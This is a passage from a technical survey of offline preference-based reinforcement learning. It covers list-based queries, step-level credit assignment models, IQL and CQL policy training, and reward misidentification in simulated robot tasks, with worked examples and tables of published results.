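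Ranking accounts for only part of this improvement, because LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability of preferring a segment becomes its return divided by the sum of the two returns, both of which LiRE keeps positive. Returns of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.75 instead of the 0.88 under the exponential formula, and a probability of 0.88 requires one return to be about seven times the other. This increases the differences between the returns of good segments. Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately on four tasks with 500 labels. The average success rate was 30 per cent with neither change, 40 with lists alone, 49 with the new formula alone and 73 with both, so lists helped much more when combined with the new formula.

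Longer lists gave better results. For pressing a button from above, success rose from 37 per cent without lists to 67 per cent with five lists and 78 per cent with a single list of 500 answers. A mistake early in an insertion can put a segment in the wrong half of the list and produce many wrong pairs. Even so, when both used the same formula on the lever task, LiRE did better with 30 per cent of answers reversed at random than random pairs did with none reversed. The method's main assumption is that anyone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A, and consistent violations of it are a more serious problem than random errors. Each comparison in an insertion also depends on the previous answer, so several people cannot easily share the work on one list.

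With very few labels, lists seem less useful than well-chosen pairs. Ten answers can rank only five or six segments. Yang and colleagues compared LiRE with OPRIDE on ten Meta-World tasks, apparently with ten queries, and LiRE averaged 60.5 and OPRIDE 67.3. The two methods address different problems, since LiRE extracts more from each segment and OPRIDE chooses which segments to ask about.

### Pairs that are too close to judge

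Choi and colleagues combined lists with disagreement queries. The combination did better than LiRE on the lever task and one of the sweeping tasks, but worse on pressing a button. They suggest that disagreement may select too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart. Measuring disagreement by counting votes makes this more likely, because tiny differences in the learned reward can split the models evenly over two nearly identical segments.

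Scripted labellers hide much of the difficulty of comparing similar segments. Shin and colleagues' script always picked the segment with the higher true return, so it correctly labelled even nearly tied pairs, where a person might guess. Choi and colleagues' script declared a tie when the two returns were close enough, and they varied that threshold. As the script declared more ties, LiRE lost its advantage, and with the widest threshold on the button task it did about as well as random pairs with the same formula. Methods that depend on fine distinctions may therefore need more labels from people than from scripts.

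CLARIFY, which Ni Mu and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses ambiguous pairs directly. According to Yang and colleagues, it refines the representation of trajectories using contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and different items far apart. The distance between two clips can then indicate how easily a person could tell them apart, so a program can skip pairs that are too close. Yang and colleagues give no scores for CLARIFY alongside OPRIDE's, so it remains unclear whether clearer questions or more policy-relevant ones are more useful.

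Avoiding close pairs can waste labels on easy questions, since a label adds nothing if every model already predicts it. A reward model trained only on obvious contrasts may also fail to distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one. The most useful pairs look clearly different to a person and draw confident, opposite predictions from the models. Information gain favours such pairs in principle, but it estimates how hard a pair is for a person to judge only from the reward models' predictions, which are least reliable when there are few labels.

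## Experiments on turning segment labels into step-by-step rewards

Each answer covers a whole clip, however well a program chooses its queries. Suppose a labeller rejects a 50-step clip in which a robot arm carries a cup for 40 steps and then drops it. The label shows only that the other clip was better, but the policy learner needs a reward for every step, including the 40 good ones. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. The usual approach assumes that a label reflects the sum of the step rewards, with every step counting equally. Newer reward models replace this sum with something closer to how people might judge a clip. They do much better on some tasks, but part of their reported advantage disappears when the sum-based model is implemented better.

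### What comparisons leave open

With the plain sum, a reward model can single out the drop only by generalising across clips. Carrying appears in both preferred and rejected clips, but dropping appears mostly in rejected ones. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons constrain only the order of clips, so they do not determine a unique reward for each step. Its model therefore also learns from the reasons people give for preferring a clip.

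The reward's offset, a constant added at every step, is a particularly harmful ambiguity. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal it, but it can change the best policy. Suppose a short route takes 10 steps with a reward of 0.5 each, and a long route takes 30 steps with a reward of 0.1 each. The short route has the higher total reward, 5 compared with 3. After adding 1 to the reward at every step, the long route has the higher total, 33 compared with 15.

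Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the plain-sum model cannot generally recover the best policy in tasks where runs can differ in length, even with unlimited labels. In their grid worlds, the model performed very badly without a stopgap for this problem.

Clips that end early can reveal the offset if the program counts the missing steps as zero. Adding 1 to each step's reward then raises the return of a run that stops after 20 steps by 20 and that of a full 50-step clip by 50, so the predicted preference changes. The ratio formula that Choi and colleagues use in LiRE also constrains the offset. Under this formula, adding 1 to each of 50 steps changes returns of 3 and 1 to 53 and 51, which lowers the probability of preferring the first clip from 0.75 to 0.51. But this information depends on people's choices following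 that ratio.

Even the relative sizes of rewards can be hard to recover. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The gamble is better if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. A labeller who always picks the clip with the higher return gives the same answers in both cases, because a win beats the safe outcome and the safe outcome beats a loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers sometimes make mistakes, and the error rate depends on the size of the win. But they would prefer the safe clip to the winning one only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Scripted labellers that never make mistakes don't provide even this information.

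### Fixing the offset and the scale

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the weights that IQL gives to recorded actions. With the setting Gao and colleagues use in the experiments below, an advantage of 3 gives a weight of 2.7, and doubling the rewards raises it to 7.4. Some preference models, such as the one in Yang and colleagues' work on reward-free representations, include a temperature, but it adds no information about reward scale because changing it affects the predictions in the same way as rescaling the rewards.

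Implementations therefore choose the offset and scale by convention. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, give the formula

$$\tilde r_t = T_{\max}\,\frac{\hat r_t - R_{\max}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the learned returns of the best and worst recorded trajectories. The division sets the scale by making these two returns differ by $T_{\max}$ if the trajectories are equally long. The subtraction is puzzling, because it takes a whole trajectory's return away from one step's reward. With returns of 400 and 100 and episodes of 1,000 steps, it would lower every step by 1,333, and falling over at once would be the best thing a hopping robot could do. The good scores that Kim and colleagues report for such robots suggest a misprint.

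In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead prevent the learned reward from going below zero in Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Without this restriction, performance fell sharply on some of these tasks. They suspect that negative rewards led the agent to end runs by taking dangerous actions that were not in the data. They acknowledge that the restriction adds an assumption that may not match the true reward. In Hopper, it also favours staying upright, as a positive constant does.

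Implementation choices can greatly affect the results. On Hopper's medium-replay recordings, the plain-sum model scored 11.6 in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 64.3 in Gao and colleagues' version, which used the same human labels. The two versions also differ in other training settings, so the restriction on negative rewards may explain only part of the gap.

### Weighting steps and using history

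Kim and colleagues question two parts of the plain-sum assumption, namely that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action and that all steps count equally. People watch a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they judge a later one, and they react strongly to remarkable moments. Preference Transformer therefore replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum,

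$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t.$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip.

The model is a transformer, a network that combines information from different positions in a sequence. Its first part summarises each step together with the steps before it. A final layer turns each summary into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The products of queries and keys determine the weights. For a clip of $H$ steps,

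$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{\langle q_i,k_t\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}e^{\langle q_i,k_j\rangle}}.$$

Because these weights add up to 1, adding a constant to every $\hat r_t$ raises both clips' scores by that constant, so the labels still do not determine the offset.

When the program relabels the archive, it keeps $\hat r_t$ and discards $w_t$. This can reverse the ranking the model learned from the labels. Suppose one clip has rewards of 2, 2 and −1 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and a steadier clip has a reward of 0.5 at each step. The weighted scores are −0.4 and 0.5, so the model correctly predicts a preference for the steadier clip. The unweighted totals are 3 and 1.5, so the policy learner favours the first clip. In a robot maze, Kim and colleagues saw the weights rise sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. They leave the use of the weights in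 policy learning to future work.

They compared the model with the plain sum using 100-step clips, randomly chosen pairs, IQL and eight training runs. The table shows average scores when a scripted labeller gave the answers. In the Robosuite tasks, a simulated arm lifts a cube or moves a can.

| Tasks | Labels per dataset | True reward | Plain sum | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four datasets) | 100 or 1,000 | 58.8 | 26.3 | 50.0 |
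| Hopper and Walker2d (four) | 100 or 500 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Robosuite (four) | 100 or 500 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 |

The plain sum did about as well as Preference Transformer everywhere except in AntMaze, where most of the difference came from two datasets (4.3 against 68.1 and 15.8 against 44.5). The scripted labeller added up step rewards with equal weights, so Preference Transformer cannot have done better by describing the labeller more accurately. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history gave the policy learner a more helpful reward. A recurrent network that used history but weighted all steps equally averaged 39.0 in AntMaze, so history may explain part of the gain, although the two networks also differ in design.

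The ten-query experiments in Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE study show a similar pattern. Preference Transformer averaged 50.4 in AntMaze, far above OPRL's 27.1, but its average of 31.4 on ten Meta-World tasks was only one point higher than OPRL's. This comparison is weaker evidence about the reward models because OPRL also differed in choosing its queries by disagreement.

With human labels on Hopper and Walker2d, Kim and colleagues report a much larger gap, with Preference Transformer averaging 83.7 and the plain sum 62.4. Gao and colleagues' versions, trained on the same labels, average 80.6 and 77.7, so most of the apparent advantage on these tasks depends on implementation details.

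### Conditioning rewards on the future

The motivating example for Hindsight Preference Learning is another gamble. The risky action leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise, while the safe action always leads to a neutral state. In the labelled clips, however, the risky action leads to the good state in three of its five appearances. Gao and colleagues trained the plain-sum model on these labels 500 times. It fitted every label each time, but in almost half the runs it gave the risky action itself a higher reward than the safe one.

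This misplaced credit does not necessarily lead to a worse policy. If the risky action gets 5 points too many and both of its outcome states get 5 too few, the total for the action and either outcome is still correct, so a learner that adds the two rewards will rank the actions correctly. Gao and colleagues accept that policy learning may recover from the error. Recovery is less likely if the learner estimates the values of the outcome states poorly or discounts later rewards heavily.

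Their model replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry model with a score in which each reward depends on what happened next in the clip:

$$\rho(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t\mid z_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed description of the next few steps, five by default. Gao and colleagues produce it with a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a stretch of behaviour and another reconstructs it. A third network, $f$, uses only the current state and action to predict which descriptions are likely. All three networks train on the unlabelled recordings.

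When relabelling the archive, the program draws 20 possible futures from $f$ and averages the rewards:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a\mid z)\big]\approx\frac{1}{20}\sum_{l=1}^{20}\hat r(s,a\mid z^{(l)}).$$

If the gamble earns 1 when it ends well and −1 when it ends badly, its average reward is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The unlabelled recordings give the correct odds, although the labelled clips make the gamble look much safer. In the 500 runs, the method consistently gave the safe action a higher reward than the gamble.

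Gao and colleagues then compared the three reward models on robot tasks, again using IQL, with five training runs each. People had labelled 500 pairs for each medium-replay dataset and 100 for each medium-expert dataset. The pen tasks, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, also used human labels.

| Dataset | True reward | Plain sum | Preference Transformer | Hindsight Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
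| Hopper medium-replay | 97.4 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 107.4 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 104.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 82.2 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 111.7 | 90.8 | 102.2 | 108.9 |
| Pen, human recordings | 78.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 70.9 |
| Pen, cloned recordings | 83.4 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 33.1 |

The plain sum did best on the Walker2d medium-replay data. Hindsight Preference Learning did best on the other five datasets, although results varied widely between runs on the Hopper medium-replay data. Its largest gain was on the human pen recordings, but a policy that imitated the preferred clips scored 36.4 there, well above both other reward models. On the cloned recordings, imitation scored 31.1, close to the 33.1 for Hindsight Preference Learning. The comparison does not include a policy trained on zero reward, so it is unclear how much these scores depend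 on the labels.

On Meta-World tasks with scripted labels, Hindsight Preference Learning kept outperforming the plain sum as Gao and colleagues increased the unlabelled data from 10 to 100 per cent of the archive. Looking further ahead generally improved performance up to a point, after which performance became erratic, probably because longer futures are harder to compress.

### Spreading labels to other steps and segments

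*Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) gives every step of a preferred trajectory the maximum reward and every step of a rejected one the minimum, without using a reward model. A state-action pair that appears in several trajectories receives the average of its rewards. The paper reports that this is generally more efficient than fitting a reward model.

The method can fail when the labelled clips are unrepresentative. In Gao and colleagues' example, a gamble usually fails but, by luck, appears in three preferred clips and only two rejected ones. With a reward of 1 for preferred clips and 0 for rejected ones, the gamble gets 0.6 and the safe action gets 0.33. Adding the expected reward of the next state gives 0.70 for the gamble and 0.67 for the safe action, so the policy would gamble.

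*LEASE* (2024) uses the reward model to create additional labels. It learns a model of the environment from the archive, generates new pairs of segments, and uses the current reward model to predict which segment in each pair people would prefer. It keeps only predictions with high confidence and low variance. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but also the ones the reward model could learn most from. If a confident prediction is wrong, the extra label reinforces the mistake.

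*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations to preference pairs from an unknown behaviour policy. It uses the similarity between recorded and demonstrated steps to help assign credit. This could distinguish carrying a cup from dropping it with fewer comparisons. However, someone must demonstrate the task, which is not always possible for behaviour missing from the archive.

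### Judging decisions by regret

A clip's total reward can also be a poor measure of how well the agent acted. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches its goal, and two clips begin 10 steps from the goal. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the plain-sum model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one.

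Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the model puts negative regret in place of the return in the Bradley–Terry formula, so people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

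If the outcomes of actions are deterministic, a clip's regret equals the value of its starting state minus the sum of its return and the value of its final state. The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of $-10-(-2-8)=0$, and the other has a regret of $-10-(-2-12)=4$. The model gives the better clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

Labels based on regret also reveal the offset. With the original rewards, choosing the long route has a regret of 2. After adding 1 to each step, choosing the short route has a regret of 18, which reverses the predicted preference. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the optimal policies. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so a complete ranking of clips reveals which actions are optimal. The proof requires labels for every possible pair of clips of a given length, but in an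 offline archive, even the best recorded clip may contain poor actions.

The model requires labellers to recognise good decisions, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task, and to prefer a sensible decision that turned out badly to a foolish one that turned out well. Knox and colleagues think that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling interface can influence which they judge.

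To test the model, they taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Predictions based on regret had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the plain sum and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to the observed answer was about 0.57 with regret and 0.54 with the plain sum. The improvement is modest, and neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs whose totals differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the clip with the greater improvement in state value, which supports the main idea of the regret model.

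Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from these preferences and computed the resulting policies. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the plain-sum model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. Some of the data had been collected to help the plain-sum model, and without that data its policies did worse than a random policy. Regret therefore had the greatest advantage when labels were scarce or poorly suited to the plain sum.

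These results do not show how well the regret model would work on a large offline archive. Computing regret requires the best policy for the reward, and that policy can change whenever the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues avoided repeated planning by approximating the best values with a library of policies, but assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. They also computed the final policies by planning in a known grid rather than learning them from recordings.

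If people judge by regret, fitting their answers with the plain sum produces a function that approximates the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, instead of a reward. Knox and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an exact copy of it would still lead to the best policy. But the unknown offset can still change which policy is best. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and a step back has an advantage of 0. If the learned function adds 1.5 to both, a round trip earns 1 point, and the robot can collect points forever by going back and forth.

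Clip length involves a trade-off. When complete trajectories start in the same state and outcomes are certain, regret and the plain sum of rewards rank them the same way, so it is safer to assume the plain sum. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that complete trajectories make credit assignment harder. Short clips make it easier to find the important step, but leave out more of the consequences that people may consider.

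### When the policy changes

Hindsight Preference Learning averages over the futures that followed each action in the recordings, and these futures depend on what the behaviour policy did next. Suppose a robot fell 90 per cent of the time after stepping onto a narrow beam because its recorded policy had poor balance. If crossing earns a reward of 1 and falling earns −1, the step onto the beam gets an average reward of −0.8. A new policy might cross safely every time, in which case the reward should be 1. The relabelled recordings would still give the step −0.8, so training on them would make the new policy less likely to step onto the beam.

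Gao and colleagues also study the case where the labelled clips and the unlabelled recordings come from different policies. Because $f$ trains on the unlabelled recordings, the rewards can reflect the odds in the data used for policy learning. They paired labels and recordings of different quality, such as labels on a mixture of expert and partly trained behaviour with recordings from a partly trained policy alone. Hindsight Preference Learning did better than the other methods on most of these combinations. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that averaging over data closer to the current policy's behaviour should give better rewards.

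That answer is incomplete for offline learning, because the archive doesn't show how the new policy would continue from a given point. The error may be small if the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, especially as the model looks only five steps ahead. But stitching is useful precisely when the new policy continues differently from the recorded behaviour. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues do not recalculate the rewards as the policy improves.

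Preference Transformer has the corresponding problem with the past. Its reward for a step can depend on up to 100 recorded steps, but the learned policy may reach the same state by another path. Kim and colleagues tried giving the policy and value function the previous predicted reward as information about the past. With human labels, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on Hopper and Walker2d. They suggest that the scores may have dropped because IQL's developers tuned its settings for policies without memory.

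Regret avoids dependence on the behaviour policy by using the future that would follow under optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between regret and the plain sum. Its preference model includes a form of the action-value function $Q$ and assumes that labellers understand how events unfold under the policy they are judging, but need not know the optimal one. The paper argues that people can learn this by watching the clips and imagining what comes next. This is plausible when the new policy resembles the recorded one, but the clips help much less with a policy whose behaviour nobody has seen.

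## Experiments on training a policy with the learned reward

After relabelling, an offline algorithm trains a policy on the learned rewards. Researchers designed most such algorithms for recordings with correct rewards, where the main danger comes from unrecorded actions. Learned rewards may also be wrong for recorded actions, so a policy that avoids unrecorded actions by staying close to the recordings can still prefer a recorded action that the reward model overrates.

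### Implicit Q-Learning on a relabelled archive

Ordinary Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. To find the best next action, it compares all of them, including those that never appear in the archive. The values of these unseen actions are guesses, and the comparison tends to pick the one that is most overestimated. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, avoids this comparison.

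IQL trains three networks: a state value $V(s)$, an action value $Q(s,a)$ and a policy $\pi$. The state value minimises

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the archive and $\tau$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $\tau=0.7$, recorded actions that are better than $V(s)$ have a weight of 0.7 and worse ones a weight of 0.3. The result is a lopsided average called an expectile. Suppose the archive shows two actions equally often in some state, and their values are 0 and 1. Then $V(s)$ is 0.5 for $\tau=0.5$ and 0.7 for $\tau=0.7$. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the recordings, $\tau=0.7$ gives 0.21. The estimate therefore leans towards the better recorded actions, but less so when they are rare.

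The action value then minimises

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The algorithm uses the learned reward $\hat r$ only here, but errors in it also affect the values of earlier actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward that is 1 point too high adds 0.37 to the value of an action taken 100 steps earlier, if that action is certain to lead to that reward.

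Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

Yang and colleagues use $\tau=0.7$ and $\alpha=3$ in OPRIDE. In the example with two equally common actions, these settings give the better action about 20 times the weight of the other, so the policy picks it 95 per cent of the time.

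### Staying near an unknown behaviour policy

A sufficiently flexible policy trained in this way approaches

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))},$$

where $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the behaviour policy. IQL never has to estimate $\mu$, because each action enters the average as often as the archive contains it. An action that never occurs gets no weight. This also works for a pooled archive, in which $\mu$ stands for the combined action frequencies of several operators. The protection is weaker in practice, because many policy networks produce one central action with some spread around it. If half the recordings steer left around a post and half steer right, such a network may steer into the post.

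Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does evaluate unrecorded actions but pushes their values down. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big],$$

where $y$ is the learned reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is dominated by the actions with the highest values, so minimising it lowers those values. The last term raises the values of recorded actions. For an action that is common in the recordings the two effects nearly cancel, whereas an unrecorded action is only pushed down. CQL needs samples of the recorded actions but, like IQL, no formula for the policy that produced them.

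### Two shifts that multiply

A learned reward has to generalise twice. People label a few segments, and the reward model extends their judgements to the whole archive. The policy then behaves differently from the archive, and visits some kinds of behaviour much more often. Let $q$ describe how often each state-action pair appears in the labelled segments, and let $e$ be the size of the reward's error at a step. Then

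$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[e]\;\le\;\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}\;\cdot\;\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\mu}(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[e].$$

Suppose a certain way of gripping a cup makes up 0.1 per cent of the labelled steps, 1 per cent of the archive and 20 per cent of the steps the new policy takes. If the reward for this grip is wrong by 0.5, it adds 0.0005 to the average error over the labelled steps, 0.005 over the archive and 0.1 under the new policy. The error it adds under the new policy is 200 times what it adds over the labelled steps.

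Choosing segments at random makes $q$ match the archive on average, but a small number of queries may miss the grip entirely. Training then increases the effect of errors in the learned reward, because it favours steps with a high learned reward, and some of these are high by mistake. IQL and CQL limit how far the policy moves from the archive, but they don't reduce the gap between the labelled segments and the rest of the archive.

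### A rare action with an uncertain reward

Suppose that in some state a common action's value is correctly estimated at 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A rare action is worth 0.3, but its estimate, based on few labels, is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A greedy policy takes the rare action and gets 0.3 less than the common action would have given. Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate gives 0.58 for the common action and 0.40 for the rare one, so the policy chooses the common action, as it would if we subtracted any multiple of the standard deviation above 0.625.

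These mistakes can happen even when the reward model is unbiased. If the error is normally distributed around the truth, one rare action of this kind has a 27 per cent chance of having a higher estimate than the common one. With 20 such actions and independent errors, the chance that at least one has a higher estimate is 99.8 per cent. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore leads to systematic over-optimisation. However, the subtraction can also rule out good actions. If the rare action were truly worth 1.2 and had the same estimate, the cautious policy would still reject it and lose 0.6.

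IQL and CQL also protect against this action, but they do so because it is rare in the recordings, without using the standard deviations. If it makes up 1 per cent of the recordings, IQL with $\alpha=3$ takes it about 2.4 per cent of the time. If we treat the state on its own, CQL with $\omega=0.01$ lowers the action's value from 0.9 to 0.45 and leaves the common action's value at about 0.6. If the overrated action made up half the recordings instead, IQL would take it 71 per cent of the time, and CQL would leave its value near 0.9.

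IQL's protection also depends on the scale of the reward. If all the values were ten times as large, IQL would take the 1-per-cent action about 99 per cent of the time, although implementations usually cap the weights, which reduces the effect.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

The usual check on a reward model is whether it predicts preferences between segments it was not trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can pass this check and still produce a poor policy. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 scripted comparisons between runs of an expert policy with varying amounts of random action. They then trained one policy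 on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training algorithm found policies with high learned reward, so a failure of the algorithm cannot explain these results. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 277, compared with 124 for the successful policy. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks.

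The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most runs the spoon approached the mouth from in front, so a smaller forward distance correlated with better feeding. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative and keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people want. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, partly because high joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the training runs.

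More recorded segments of the same kind would not expose the error. Let $x$ be the distance in front of the mouth, and compare the rewards $-|x|$ and $-x$. If every recorded position has a positive $x$, the two rewards are equal at every recorded step, so they rank every pair of segments the same way and have the same accuracy. But at $x=-0.2$, behind the mouth, they are $-0.2$ and $+0.2$. Even if a few recordings do reach such positions, they have little effect on the average accuracy over all pairs. In the feeding task, an accuracy of 97.6 per cent corresponds to about 42 wrong answers among 1,770 test pairs, but the average does not show whether these errors involve behaviour that training will favour.

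Accuracy also predicted policy performance poorly when Tien and colleagues compared reward models. With noisy labels, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 98.5 per cent. The reward models trained on noisy labels matched the true reward more closely than the others on the behaviour used for reward learning, but less closely on the behaviour that the policies produced.

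Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching policy. For itch scratching, adding an explicit signal for a successful scratch to the input helped, but more data and a larger network did not.

These policies learned by acting in a simulator for a million steps, so they could move much further from the labelled behaviour than an offline policy normally would. IQL would be unlikely to put a spoon behind the head if the archive had no recordings of it there. Offline learning can still go wrong if the misleading correlation holds in the labelled segments but not in the rest of the archive. Suppose all the labelled clips with fast arm movements happen to be successful, while the unlabelled clips include plenty of fast flailing. The reward model will then assign high reward to the flailing, and an algorithm that stays within the data can still learn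 it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion and treats it as a distinct problem for offline preference learning.

### Restricting the policy to well-supported actions

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, prevent the policy from choosing unusual actions at all. Their method, PRC, first trains a policy $\pi_b$ to imitate the archive. In principle it then allows only the actions

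$$\mathcal{A}'(s)=\{a:\pi_b(a\mid s)\ge p\}$$

and maximises the learned reward among them. In practice, the imitator produces a single action for each state, and the new policy may add a correction of at most $r$ in each dimension. A robot with two motors can therefore choose any point in a small square around the imitated action.

Xu, Suresh and colleagues compared PRC with policies that had no such limit and with policies penalised for differing from the imitator, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, the average scores were 57.9 without a limit, 58.9 with the KL penalty and 74.4 with PRC. Relabelling the archive and training with IQL scored 65.3, and IQL with the true reward scored 81.2. During training without a limit or with the KL penalty, the learned return sometimes rose while the true return fell. With PRC, the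 two moved together in the examples they show. Tien and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but the policy exploited it and performed even worse.

The PRC experiments are only partly offline. The reward model and the imitator learned from recorded data, but the policy then trained on transitions from the environment. The scores are for the best policy seen during training, which a user could not identify without the true reward. Labels were also plentiful, with a million labelled pairs for the reward model, so the experiments mainly concern the shift from the recorded data to the new policy.

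PRC does not correct the reward error. If it excludes the rare action in the example above, the error does no harm, but if it allows that action, it leaves the estimate of 0.9 unchanged and the policy can choose it. When an archive comes from several operators, the imitator's action may also be an average that none of them would have taken, and PRC then draws its box around that average. This may help explain why PRC scored only 47.0 on the Hopper medium-replay data, which mix many stages of training, while the KL penalty scored 53.1.

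### Penalising uncertain rewards

A direct treatment of reward error lowers the reward wherever the reward models disagree. Provable Data Sharing (PDS), which Hao Hu, Yiqin Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains an ensemble and relabels the archive with a pessimistic estimate of the form

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the ensemble's average, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $k$ the strength of the penalty. Unlike IQL or CQL, this can lower the value of an overrated action that is common in the archive, as long as the models disagree about it.

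Yang and colleagues added the penalty to Preference Transformer and tested it with ten queries per task. They also tested OPRIDE's own remedy, a smaller discount for uncertain values, with randomly chosen queries.

| Task | Preference Transformer | With reward penalty (PDS) | Smaller discount, random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin-picking | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 |
| button-press-wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
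| door-close | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
| faucet-close | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
| peg-insert-side | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| reach | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| sweep | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 |

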